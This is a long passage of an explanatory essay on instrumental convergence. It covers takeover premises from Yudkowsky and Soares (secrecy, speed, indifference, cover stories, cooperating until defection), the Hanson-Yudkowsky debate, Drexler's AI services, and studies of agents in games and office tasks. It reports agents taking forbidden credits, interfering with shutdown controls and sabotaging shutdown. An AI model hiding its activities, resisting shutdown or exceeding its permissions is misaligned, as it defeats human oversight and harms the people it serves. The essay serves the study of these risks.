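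Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a superintelligence to want factories and supply chains under its own control. They think it would favor technologies that it could put into use quickly and soon run without human help, and that it would use the first of these to speed up research into others. They reach these conclusions by asking what they would do in the AI's position, assuming that a superintelligence would find strategies at least as good. This avoids the magazine artist's mistake, because they attribute human planning to the AI but not human tastes. The exercise can show that an AI would have a reason to try something, but it gives much less evidence about whether the attempt would succeed.

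### Speed, secrecy, rivals and indifference

These forecasts go well beyond the claim that better technology is useful, and the takeover scenarios need several more premises.

Bostrom suggested in 2003 that the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years. In *Don't worry about superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar summarizes the reasoning in Bostrom's 2014 book, which is that AI systems will become able to improve their own minds and that repeated improvements will lead to an "intelligence explosion". Agar thinks it is rational to assume that people will solve the problem of an unfriendly superintelligence. Even if the explosion happens, factories may not improve as quickly as software, because experiments and construction take time. If a nanofactory takes twenty years to develop, other people have that long to copy, regulate or prepare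 for it.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would prefer fast plans, "all else equal", because slow plans have more time to go wrong. If each year brings a 1 percent chance of something ruining the plan, a plan that takes a week has about a 0.02 percent chance of being ruined, while a plan that takes a hundred years has a 63 percent chance. The condition "all else equal" is important because a hurried plan might skip necessary tests or attract more attention.

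Attracting attention matters because the takeover scenarios also assume secrecy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to hide its activities for as long as people could still stop it. Research done on a computer would be easier to hide than manufacturing. One gram of equipment that doubled every day would need a large power station after about a month, which people would probably notice. An AI whose owners wanted it to build factories would not need secrecy, at least until its plans differed from theirs.

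The scenarios also assume that no rival is powerful enough to interfere. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that the first superintelligence would quite possibly be unrivaled. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would try to stay that way, because a second superintelligence might take a share of the universe's resources or destroy the first. They say this could force a young AI to act before it was ready, since it would not control when people built the next one. Some people hope several superintelligences would keep one another in check. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a group that had agreed to divide everything among its members would have the same reason to keep newcomers out.

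Finally, the AI has to be indifferent to people, or at least not care enough about them to hold back. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that it doesn't have to hate anyone. Convergence can't establish indifference, because an AI that cared about people would want better technology too. Yudkowsky and Soares support this premise with a separate argument that current training methods produce goals that researchers find hard to predict or shape. They accept that a smarter-than-human AI could care deeply about people, but they don't expect a race to build such an AI to produce one that does.

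If these four premises were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. But they aren't independent, because a very fast project is easier to keep secret and gives rivals less time to appear. If the premise about speed is true, the premises about secrecy and rivals are more likely to be true too.

### Could one project make nearly everything it needs?

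The premises about secrecy and rivals depend partly on how much an AI project would have to buy from other people. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on a blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself extremely quickly.

Hanson begins by imagining a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asks what would convince an investor that this could work. The closest real example he knows is Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968, Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing.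 But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation is that most tools need thousands of small improvements as well as a few brilliant insights, and those improvements usually come from a large community of builders and users.

#### Hanson's case for dependence

Hanson had been making a broader version of this argument for years. *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson 1999) groups nanotechnology that can make anything on demand with space colonies and other visions of a future in which some part of the economy hardly depends on the rest. Hanson points out that a worldwide division of labor made people rich, and he doubts that they will give it up soon.

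In *Selections from my 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky"*, extracts he republished during the debate, Hanson argues that a self-sufficient colony would be easier to build in Antarctica than in space, but few people seem interested in building either. Small isolated groups are becoming more capable, but so are small groups that trade, which remain far ahead. Hanson also argues that a Drexler-style factory would have to automate everything, including quality control, waste management and recovery from errors. He thought this would take AI far more advanced than anything that existed.

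That last objection is weaker against a superintelligence, which might be able to provide the automation itself. Yudkowsky (1999) made a similar exception in *Re: Dreams of Autarky*, a message to a mailing list. He expected that a sudden takeover using nanotechnology would require at least a small country or a very large laboratory, and that a small laboratory could do it only if AI could already do much of the design work.

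#### Yudkowsky's case for independence

In 2008, Yudkowsky argued that a project that makes more of its own inputs can also improve more of them. Engelbart's team could write better software, but it had to buy its chips and electricity and couldn't make either cheaper. If a molecular factory could make solar cells and collect its own raw materials, improving the factory could make energy cheaper, which would help it build more factories. The project would keep these gains, and they would compound.

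Yudkowsky accepted that a factory would become self-sufficient only gradually. It might make 25 percent of its own parts at first, then 90 percent, then 99 percent, and still need one expensive computer chip from outside. An invented example shows how much difference the last few percent make. Suppose the parts for one factory would cost a million dollars on the open market, and a project has 100 million dollars to spend. For simplicity, any parts its existing factories can make are free.

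| Share of parts made by existing factories | New factories the project can afford |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100 |
| 90% | 1,000 |
| 99% | 10,000 |
| 100% | No limit from the budget |

A project that makes 99 percent of what it needs is a hundred times better off than when it bought everything, but a chip maker can still stop its growth by refusing to sell to it. Hanson's argument therefore has some force until the project can make very nearly everything itself.

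The two men agreed that automation would probably increase gradually. Yudkowsky said that automating one step of a process brings little benefit while people still do the others, because they slow the whole process down. But the incentive to automate becomes enormous, he said, when there are huge numbers of operations, just as nobody could supervise every transistor on a chip. He expected the people in a molecular factory to become more like computer system administrators, each looking after more and more equipment, until some places needed nobody.

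Hanson replied that an automated factory need not be self-sufficient. Different groups could each automate what they did best and send one another the results. Yudkowsky pointed out that computers could work that way too, since sending information costs almost nothing. Yet a typical computer has its own general-purpose processor and doesn't send hard calculations to distant specialized machines. He admitted that this comparison proved nothing about factories. Hanson thought that both industries had probably adapted well to present conditions, and that nobody knew how future conditions would change them.

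Hanson's *Social Implications of Nanotech* (2003) separates two assumptions that people often combine. One is that placing atoms exactly will become cheap. The other is that general-purpose factories will displace most specialized ones, as general-purpose computers displaced most signal-processing equipment. A world could have atomic precision and still have thousands of interdependent specialized factories. In an earlier draft, Hanson called the radical scenarios less likely than the conventional ones but thought they would affect society more severely.

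#### Large plants and small ones

Some of the disagreement is about economies of scale. Hanson says that when a plant processes bulk materials, its output rises with the volume of its equipment, while its cost tends to rise with the surface area. Roughly:

cost ∝ output^(2/3)

A plant with a thousand times the output costs about a hundred times as much, so equipment costs per unit of output are only a tenth as high. This favors a few huge plants, but transport costs favor many small ones, which can also deliver faster and offer more variety.

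The rule might not apply to a nanofactory. If it consists mainly of identical microscopic devices, doubling its output means doubling the number of devices, so a large factory would have little advantage over a small one. But a nanofactory of any size would still need purified feedstock, which could well be cheaper to make in a large chemical plant.

Hanson concluded that the less local manufacturing is, the harder it would be for an AI to build what it needs without anyone noticing. Yudkowsky answered that an AI with good social skills could invent cover stories for its purchases. He also suggested that it could start with very little, because ribosomes are already fairly general factories. Hanson replied that this assumed an extreme degree of intelligence, since a machine only a week old would have to know how to build a small industry "more powerful than the entire rest of the world".

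#### Cliffs and slopes

Yudkowsky distinguished three ways that a technology could develop. If progress is smooth enough, nobody can take over, even if competitors share nothing. If progress is steeper, a competitor that keeps its discoveries to itself can pull ahead, but sharing prevents this. If there are cliffs, one discovery can let its owner take over the world, even if everyone shared their earlier discoveries. He thought sharing would probably help with nanotechnology, and that AI was more likely to have cliffs.

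He also compared two options for an AI with a decisive lead and no concern for people. Sharing its technology and trading might be worth 10 units of utility to it, and taking over the universe might be worth 1,000. If a failed takeover is worth nothing, the AI should attempt one whenever it has more than a 1 percent chance of success. The comparison also depends on the AI being able to make use of a universe. For the milk agent, trading for a carton and taking over the universe to get one would be worth about the same, except that trading is much quicker.

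Hanson worried that this way of thinking could bring about the conflict it describes. Competition over any large technology can look like total war if people expect others to treat it that way, and governments have wasted a lot of money on races they believed they had to win. He wanted a much stronger argument that AI would differ from earlier technologies.

#### Evidence that would count

Hanson lists conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The gap tends to be large if earlier wins make later ones easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It tends to be small if competitors need inputs from one another, share standards or can easily copy the leader. He observes that farming and industry spread more evenly than some earlier innovations, and attributes this mainly to leaking information. Yudkowsky agrees with the list but adds how quickly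 a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement.

Hanson's view gains support if leading AI companies and factories buy more from outsiders as they become more capable, and if rivals soon match each advance. Yudkowsky's view gains support if one project makes a growing share of its own chips, energy and machinery, and its costs fall much faster than everyone else's.

The length of the leader's advantage has to be compared with how fast its equipment doubles. If two projects grow at the same rate and one starts earlier by a time *L*, its advantage in equipment is:

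2^(L/T)

Here *T* is the doubling time. A week's lead gives the first project 128 times as much equipment if the equipment doubles every day, but only about 1.3 percent more if it doubles every year. Even the larger advantage might not be decisive. Yudkowsky noted that a project with a week's lead in self-copying machines would still have to design everything it wanted them to make, and that design and debugging could take much longer than a week.

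### Whether nanotechnology weakens the case

Some people who worry about AI wish others would stop mentioning nanotechnology. A materials scientist writing as leplen raised this issue in 2013 in *For FAI*, a post on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people share Yudkowsky's concerns. "FAI" stands for "friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals are good for people.

leplen accepted that a smarter-than-human AI could take control of the world, and thought it could do so by familiar means such as persuasion and better planning. Adding molecular nanotechnology therefore seemed unnecessary. An AI that takes over using nanotechnology can't be more likely than an AI that takes over by any means at all, although the detailed story may sound more convincing. To a reader who knows some physics, it may sound less convincing. leplen compared building with atoms to assembling a Lego model by shaking the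 box while blindfolded, and admitted that an early encounter with the claim about nanotechnology would have been enough to make the whole subject look like science fiction.

Several readers replied that nanotechnology was only an example. One took the real claim to be that an AI would invent some powerful technology or find a much better use for an existing one. The reader thought there were a dozen possibilities, so at least one would probably work. If each of twelve technologies had an independent 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one success would be:

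1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72

But the technologies might share an obstacle. If all of them required an AI to get by with very few experiments, and there was only a 20 percent chance that it could, the chance of developing at least one of them would be at most 20 percent, however long the list was.

Another reader described nanotechnology as a lower bound on what an AI could do. On this view, the scenario requires only that nanotechnology or something equally powerful be possible. This is a fair reply to the complaint about unnecessary detail, but it is less useful for predicting how long a takeover would take or whether people would notice it, because both depend on which technology the AI uses.

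Readers also disagreed about whether the example was useful for teaching. One defended it because people often assume that a computer will always need humans to do things for it, and a self-copying factory shows how that could change. Another objected that a story about God or the Devil would serve equally well. The first reader answered that nanotechnology, unlike those stories, might play a large part in the future. So its value as an example depends on whether it would work, which is the question leplen wanted to avoid.

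Yudkowsky referred leplen to *Nanosystems* for the physics. leplen replied that Yudkowsky might consider the matter settled but his audience didn't, and that it was better not to ask people to accept two controversial claims when one was enough.

One reader thought the discussion was confusing what persuades people with what is true. If the same precautions would work whether or not an AI could develop nanotechnology, leaving nanotechnology out of the argument would do no harm. But if nanotechnology calls for different precautions, people who had heard only an argument without it might oppose the ones they needed. For example, inspecting large factories would be a sensible safeguard against an AI that depended on them, but not against one that could do the same work with desk-sized equipment.

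### Drexler's AI services

The forecasts so far are about an AI agent that pursues better technology. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argues that people could get the technology without building such an agent. He expects AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each doing a particular kind of task, such as translating a document, with limited time and resources. Developing new AI services could itself be a service, so AI research could become very fast without any single system rewriting itself.

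In a nanofactory project, one AI service might suggest chemical reactions, another simulate them and another look for mistakes, while people compare the results and decide what to build. Together, the services might be far better at engineering than any human team, but none of them would need the goal of building a nanofactory or any goal about what happens after its task is finished. The people and companies that hired the services would still have convergent reasons to seek the technology, and might compete for it as fiercely as ever.

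Drexler argues that once people have a full range of AI services, they will have no compelling practical reason to build a general agent with its own long-term goals, though he doesn't claim that superintelligent agents are impossible. He also thinks people could use very capable services to protect themselves if somebody built a dangerous agent anyway.

The usual reply is that people will build long-running agents because they don't want to manage every task themselves. Bostrom allowed in 2003 that specialized superintelligences might be feasible, but he expected a general one to be able to make its own plans. Yudkowsky's point about automation may explain why companies might prefer an AI that plans for itself. Suppose a project has 1,000 tasks, an AI service does each in one minute, and a person spends ten minutes checking each result. The project takes about 183 hours, and more than 90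 percent of that is checking. An agent that ran the whole project by itself would finish in about 17 hours.

A supporter of AI services could answer that people don't need to check everything. If other services handled the routine checks in parallel and a person reviewed the work after every hundred tasks, the project would take a little over 18 hours. An agent would then save very little time, but it would have a larger advantage in work that people can't easily divide up in advance, such as research in which each result changes the next step.

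Someone might also build an agent out of curiosity, or connect a set of services in a loop that keeps choosing new tasks. How dangerous this would be depends partly on who is right in the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky. If an agent has to rely on a wide economy of capable services, its owners and suppliers have many opportunities to stop it. But a single agent that can quickly make everything it needs might cause a disaster, even if nearly everyone else had followed Drexler's advice.

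### The same prediction for a benevolent AI

If the argument is right, a kind AI will seek better technology just as an indifferent one will. An AI whose goal is to eradicate malaria and one whose goal is to make paperclips could both begin by building a nanofactory. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom recommends giving a superintelligence philanthropic goals, and expects that it could then use advanced nanotechnology to eliminate disease, poverty and environmental destruction, and could also offer people much longer lives.

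Bostrom used this to argue for developing superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible. He thought that nanotechnology could threaten human survival if people used it in war or terrorism, and that a friendly superintelligence could reduce the danger. Suppose that nanotechnology has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and superintelligence has a 20 percent chance. If nanotechnology comes first, the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28 percent. If superintelligence comes first and a successful one removes the danger from nanotechnology, the total is 20 percent. But this assumes that waiting wouldn't make superintelligence safer. If researchers used the extra time to reduce its risk to 10 percent, the total with nanotechnology first would be 19 percent, and waiting would be slightly better.

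Because good and bad goals can both lead an AI to develop the same technology, seeing it do so may reveal very little about its goals. Suppose we are 80 percent confident that a system is benevolent, and that a benevolent system and an indifferent one would each have a 90 percent chance of developing a nanofactory. If the system develops one, we should still be 80 percent confident. How it develops the nanofactory can be much more informative. If a benevolent system would have a 5 percent chance of hiding the project from its developers and an indifferent one would have a 50 percent chance, then discovering a hidden project should reduce our confidence to about 29 percent.

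Secrecy in an AI's technology project would be a warning sign, but openness would be weaker evidence that the AI was safe. Bostrom points out that an agent that cares only about digits of pi might behave well while cooperating with people was the best way to get more digits. It would ask permission and share its results, but it would stop cooperating once it expected to get more digits without us.

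## What present AI systems do when better tools would help

Paperclip makers and pi calculators are imaginary, but companies now sell AI systems that can work on a task for hours and choose many of the steps themselves. Most of these systems rely on language models. If better tools are useful for almost any goal, these systems might already be seeking them.

Good evidence that AI systems seek better tools as a means to their goals would meet three conditions: someone gives the system a goal other than developing technology, the system decides without any suggestion to work on better tools, and it does so because the tools would help with the goal. Suppose someone asks an AI system to rename ten thousand files, and it writes a short program instead of renaming them one by one. This meets the first two conditions. To check the third, we could ask it to rename three files, which would be faster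 to do by hand. If it still writes a program, it may have written the first one out of habit.

A system that does research because its developers told it to doesn't meet the test, since the research is its task. Neither does a system that develops technology in a game that awards points for doing so.

### Research in a factory game

In the computer game Factorio, players mine ore, smelt it and build machines, and can eventually make a rocket. They can also research technologies that unlock faster machines. Research uses up "science packs", which the factory has to make, so it temporarily leaves fewer resources for expansion. Researching a late technology such as the rocket silo takes about 300 times the resources of early research into automation.

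*Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025) tests language models on the game Factorio, which they play by writing Python programs. In the open-ended version, each model had to "build the largest factory possible" and was given eight runs of 5,000 steps. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-Mini, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B.

The production score is the value of everything the factory has made, minus the value of everything it has used up:

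score = Σ V(i) × (P(i) − C(i))

Here V(i) is the value of one item of type *i*, P(i) is the number produced and C(i) is the number consumed. Using a science pack for research cancels out the points for making it, and the machines that made it could have made something else. Research is therefore a real investment that improves the score only if it leads to more or better production later. However, the formula gives slightly more credit for items with more ingredients, and research unlocks some of those items.

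Claude had the highest median score, 293,206, compared with 54,998 for Llama. Claude built a laboratory, supplied it with power and science packs, and unlocked electric mining drills about 3,000 steps into the game. The paper's results section says that only Claude consistently put resources into research, although the introduction says GPT-4o also invested heavily in it.

Hopkins and colleagues conclude that agents that invest in technology score much higher, noting that Claude's score rose from about 200,000 to 300,000 after it began using the new drills. But a score that climbed steadily to 200,000 in 3,000 steps would reach about 333,000 by step 5,000 without any new drills, so these totals don't show that the research raised its score. Claude was also better at building factories in general. In 24 separate tasks where every technology was already available, it succeeded 21.9 percent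 of the time, compared with 6.3 percent for Llama, so it might have had the highest score even without its laboratory. Running Claude again with research switched off would show how much the laboratory helped.

Most of the other models invested little in research, though this may not have been a deliberate choice. Gemini spent 100 steps making more than 300 wooden chests by hand. In one run, GPT-4o misused the same command for 78 steps in a row. GPT-4o-Mini gave up twice and kept asking for a reset.

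Claude's research meets the test only in part. Claude's goal was to build a large factory, and research was a means to it. But the researchers had given every model a guide to the game and a list of commands, including one for choosing research. A goal with no upper limit also gives an agent an unusually strong reason to invest, so it would be more surprising if a model did research when it only had to make ten iron plates.

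All six models are now old, and newer ones might play very differently. In *FLE v0.3*, one of the developers, noddybear, has since announced a version that works with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Hopkins and colleagues also suggest using the environment to study instrumental convergence by measuring resource acquisition, territorial expansion and defense. Research spending would be an obvious addition.

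### Strategy games

Language models have been developing technology in games for several years. In 2023, Guanzhi Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to run Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. Voyager progressed from wooden tools to diamond ones and saved the programs it wrote for reuse. But its assigned goal was to discover as many different things as possible, which included finding new tools.

The trade-off in developing technology is clearer in games like Civilization, in which players build up a nation over hundreds of turns. *SAGA* (2026), a study of language models playing this kind of game, explains that technology, armies and new settlements all draw on the same pool of city output.

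*CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) reports 23 full games of Civilization VI played by models from four families. The models won three, all by "science victory", which requires a player to develop advanced technology and then complete a series of space projects. These wins are weak evidence of convergence because technology is part of the victory condition itself. The researchers also gave the models a playbook for organizing their turns.

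Four of the games took place on a map where only a military victory counts. This map is a better test because technology there is useful only as a means, for example to get better weapons. An agent that bought research early in the game instead of more soldiers would be choosing better tools over immediate strength. But no model won on this map, and four games are too few to establish a pattern. The two measures Andrews and colleagues introduce cover how often agents check the state of the wider game and whether they carry out their own plans. Other researchers could use the complete game logs the team has released to find out how much the agents spent on research.

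### Tests of other instrumental goals

Researchers have tested language models more directly for self-preservation and resource acquisition, two other goals on Bostrom's list. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven computer tasks resembling ordinary office work. In one, the model has to keep a cloud service running on too small a budget. It can scale the service down and ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without the required approval. In another, it can interfere with the controls that are about to end a long computation.

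Each model did each task three times in each of eight versions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut. The table shows how often the ten models together took it in six of the versions.

| Version of the task | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
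|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut | 1.9% |
| Rules forbid it, and success is critical | 1.9% |
| Rules are vague | 6.7% |
| Rules allow it | 8.1% |
| Rules allow it, but it doesn't help with the task | 0.5% |
| Rules forbid it, but the official method doesn't work | 17.6% |

When the rules allowed the shortcut, the agents took it in 17 of the 210 runs where it was useful and in one of the 210 where it wasn't. This is good evidence that they were responding to its usefulness. Telling them that success was critical made no difference.

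Small changes to the instructions could have a large effect. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models, when the official method didn't work, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs, but in 4 of 18 when reminded of the policy. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also discuss earlier experiments in which models often sabotaged their own shutdown while doing simple maths problems. Later analysis suggested that unclear instructions explained much of that behavior.

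Testing Bostrom's claim about technology requires a different kind of task from the seven office tasks, none of which lets an agent choose between starting work immediately and first developing a better tool. Every shortcut in them uses something that already exists, such as another team's credits or a more powerful account. The tasks also mostly test whether agents break rules, but an agent could seek better technology without breaking any.

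In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) study what a model writes rather than what it does. They use InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks about hacking, deception, self-replication, avoiding shutdown, hiding unwanted behavior, and pretending to share people's goals. It has no category for technology either. They gave the tasks to 16 versions of one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at successive points in its training. An AI judge decided which answers showed instrumental reasoning.

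The judge found such instrumental reasoning in 25 percent of the answers after the model had trained on example answers, and in 38 percent after training on preferences between answers. During the last stage, which rewarded correct solutions to problems whose answers a computer can check, the figure peaked at 46 percent and then fell to 12 percent. For a larger version of the model, it fell from 36 percent before this stage to 22 percent at the end. So rewarding a model for achieving results doesn't always make it write more about avoiding shutdown or deceiving people.

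However, the exact figures depend heavily on the judge. At the peak, a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55 percent of the answers. If it had labeled the answers at random, it would have agreed on 46 to 54 percent. The two judges agreed on 88 percent of the final model's answers, but a second judge that never found instrumental reasoning would have agreed with the first just as often.

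### AI that does AI research

AI companies already use AI to develop better AI. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Humans supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. News reports differ on how much of the company's code Claude writes. The Next Web's headline is *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while The Decoder's is *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Both articles report that the company's main constraint is now the time people need to review the code.

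These figures suggest that an AI system can do a large share of the work of developing a complicated technology, an ability an agent would need to pursue better technology by itself. They don't show whether Claude would do this work if nobody had asked. People at Anthropic choose what to research, much as they would if they were hiring Drexler's AI services. According to The Decoder, Anthropic believes it is on a path where AI makes research more efficient while people stay in control of its direction. Anthropic has its own reasons to want better AI, and Claude may be doing the work only because it was asked to.

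A modest project could be better evidence of an AI system's motive than a much more impressive one. Suppose a hospital asks a system to plan next month's shifts, and it first spends two hours writing better scheduling software that nobody requested. If it does this only when the software will save more than two hours, it is treating technology as a means to an end.

### Planning, imitation and instructions

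An agent that would benefit from better tools may fail to invest in them because it plans badly. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), language models in a simulated job market choose between training and bidding for work. Agents that think only one period ahead spend too much time bidding. Suppose a worker can earn $100 a day, or train for three days and then earn $150 a day. Over ten days, she would earn $1,000 without training and $1,050 with it. But until she finishes training, a day of work pays $100 and a day of training pays nothing, so she will never train if she considers only the current day's pay.

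Other simulations suggest that many models are poor at managing resources over long periods. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), models had to keep a simulated company in business. They succeeded in 16 percent of attempts, and five of the 11 models failed every time, while the human experts always succeeded. In the Civilization games, the models carried out about half to two-thirds of the plans they had made for the next ten turns. When a model like this doesn't invest in technology, the result is very weak evidence of what a competent planner would do.

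Imitation can have the opposite effect and make an agent seem more interested in technology than it is. Language models learn from text that probably includes advice on how to play Factorio and Civilization, and much of this advice recommends research. A model could follow it without working out whether research would help in its current game. A supporter of Bostrom's argument might reply that we should expect the model to develop technology either way, which is reasonable in familiar situations. But an agent that only imitates people might do pointless research when the usual advice is wrong, or miss an opportunity no human has written about.

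Instructions can have a similar effect. In the 24 separate Factorio tasks, the researchers told agents in the prompt to "advance toward more complex automation" and to write reusable functions, so an agent that wrote itself a useful function was doing as instructed.

Of these results, Claude's use of electric drills comes closest to fitting Bostrom's argument, but it isn't clear why Claude used them. Claude might have worked out that the drills were worth building, remembered advice from other players, or taken a hint from the guide. So there is little direct evidence that present systems seek better technology because it serves their goals.

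### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could test this with a simulated workshop that no human has written about. The agent has 100 turns to make as many crates as it can, and it makes one each turn. A manual lists two projects, each of which takes 20 turns. "Procedure 7" doubles the agent's output, so an agent that completes it first will make 160 crates. "Advanced technology" raises output by only 10 percent, so an agent that completes it first will make 88, fewer than the 100 it would make by skipping both projects. The agent's instructions mention only the crates. The table shows what we would expect from agents that choose in different ways.

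| How the agent chooses | "Procedure 7" | "Advanced technology" |
|---|---|---|
| Works out what serves its goal | Starts it | Ignores it |
| Imitates human players | Ignores it | Starts it |
| Thinks one turn ahead | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| Waits for a hint in the prompt | Ignores it | Ignores it |

Further versions would distinguish agents that plan badly from agents that need a hint. In one, the researchers would give the agent the expected totals for both projects without recommending either. An agent that then started Procedure 7 had probably failed to calculate the totals before. In another, the prompt would encourage the agent to improve its equipment but omit the totals. An agent that started both projects would be following the hint whether or not it helped. The researchers should also swap the projects' names in half the runs, in case the names affect a model's choice.

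The goal should vary too, because Bostrom's claim is about agents with many different goals. An agent that needs only 50 crates has no use for either project, while one that needs 120 can't succeed without Procedure 7. Other agents could be told to deliver messages or protect a warehouse, with projects that would help them. If the same model started the useful projects for nearly all of these goals and ignored the useless ones, that would be strong evidence that it seeks technology as a means. The researchers could then make a useful project depend on equipment that belongs to someone else, to see whether the agent would ask for it, take it or do without.

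If a model started a project 60 percent of the time in one version of the experiment and 40 percent in another, researchers would need roughly 100 runs of each to detect the difference reliably. Each Civilization game cost $31 to $229, so 200 runs at those prices would cost $6,200 to $45,800. A simpler simulation could be much cheaper.

*Factoriax* (2026), a fast simulator modeled on Factorio, might be a good starting point because it includes a level editor. In its first challenge, a single patch of ground contains enough ore to make a rocket, but the agent has to build a factory to finish on time. The simulator is meant for reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error. An agent trained only in the simulator would never have read a strategy guide, so it couldn't be imitating one. But it might build factories out of habit, because training had rewarded that. To check this,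 researchers could give it a task that is faster to do by hand and see whether it still builds a factory.
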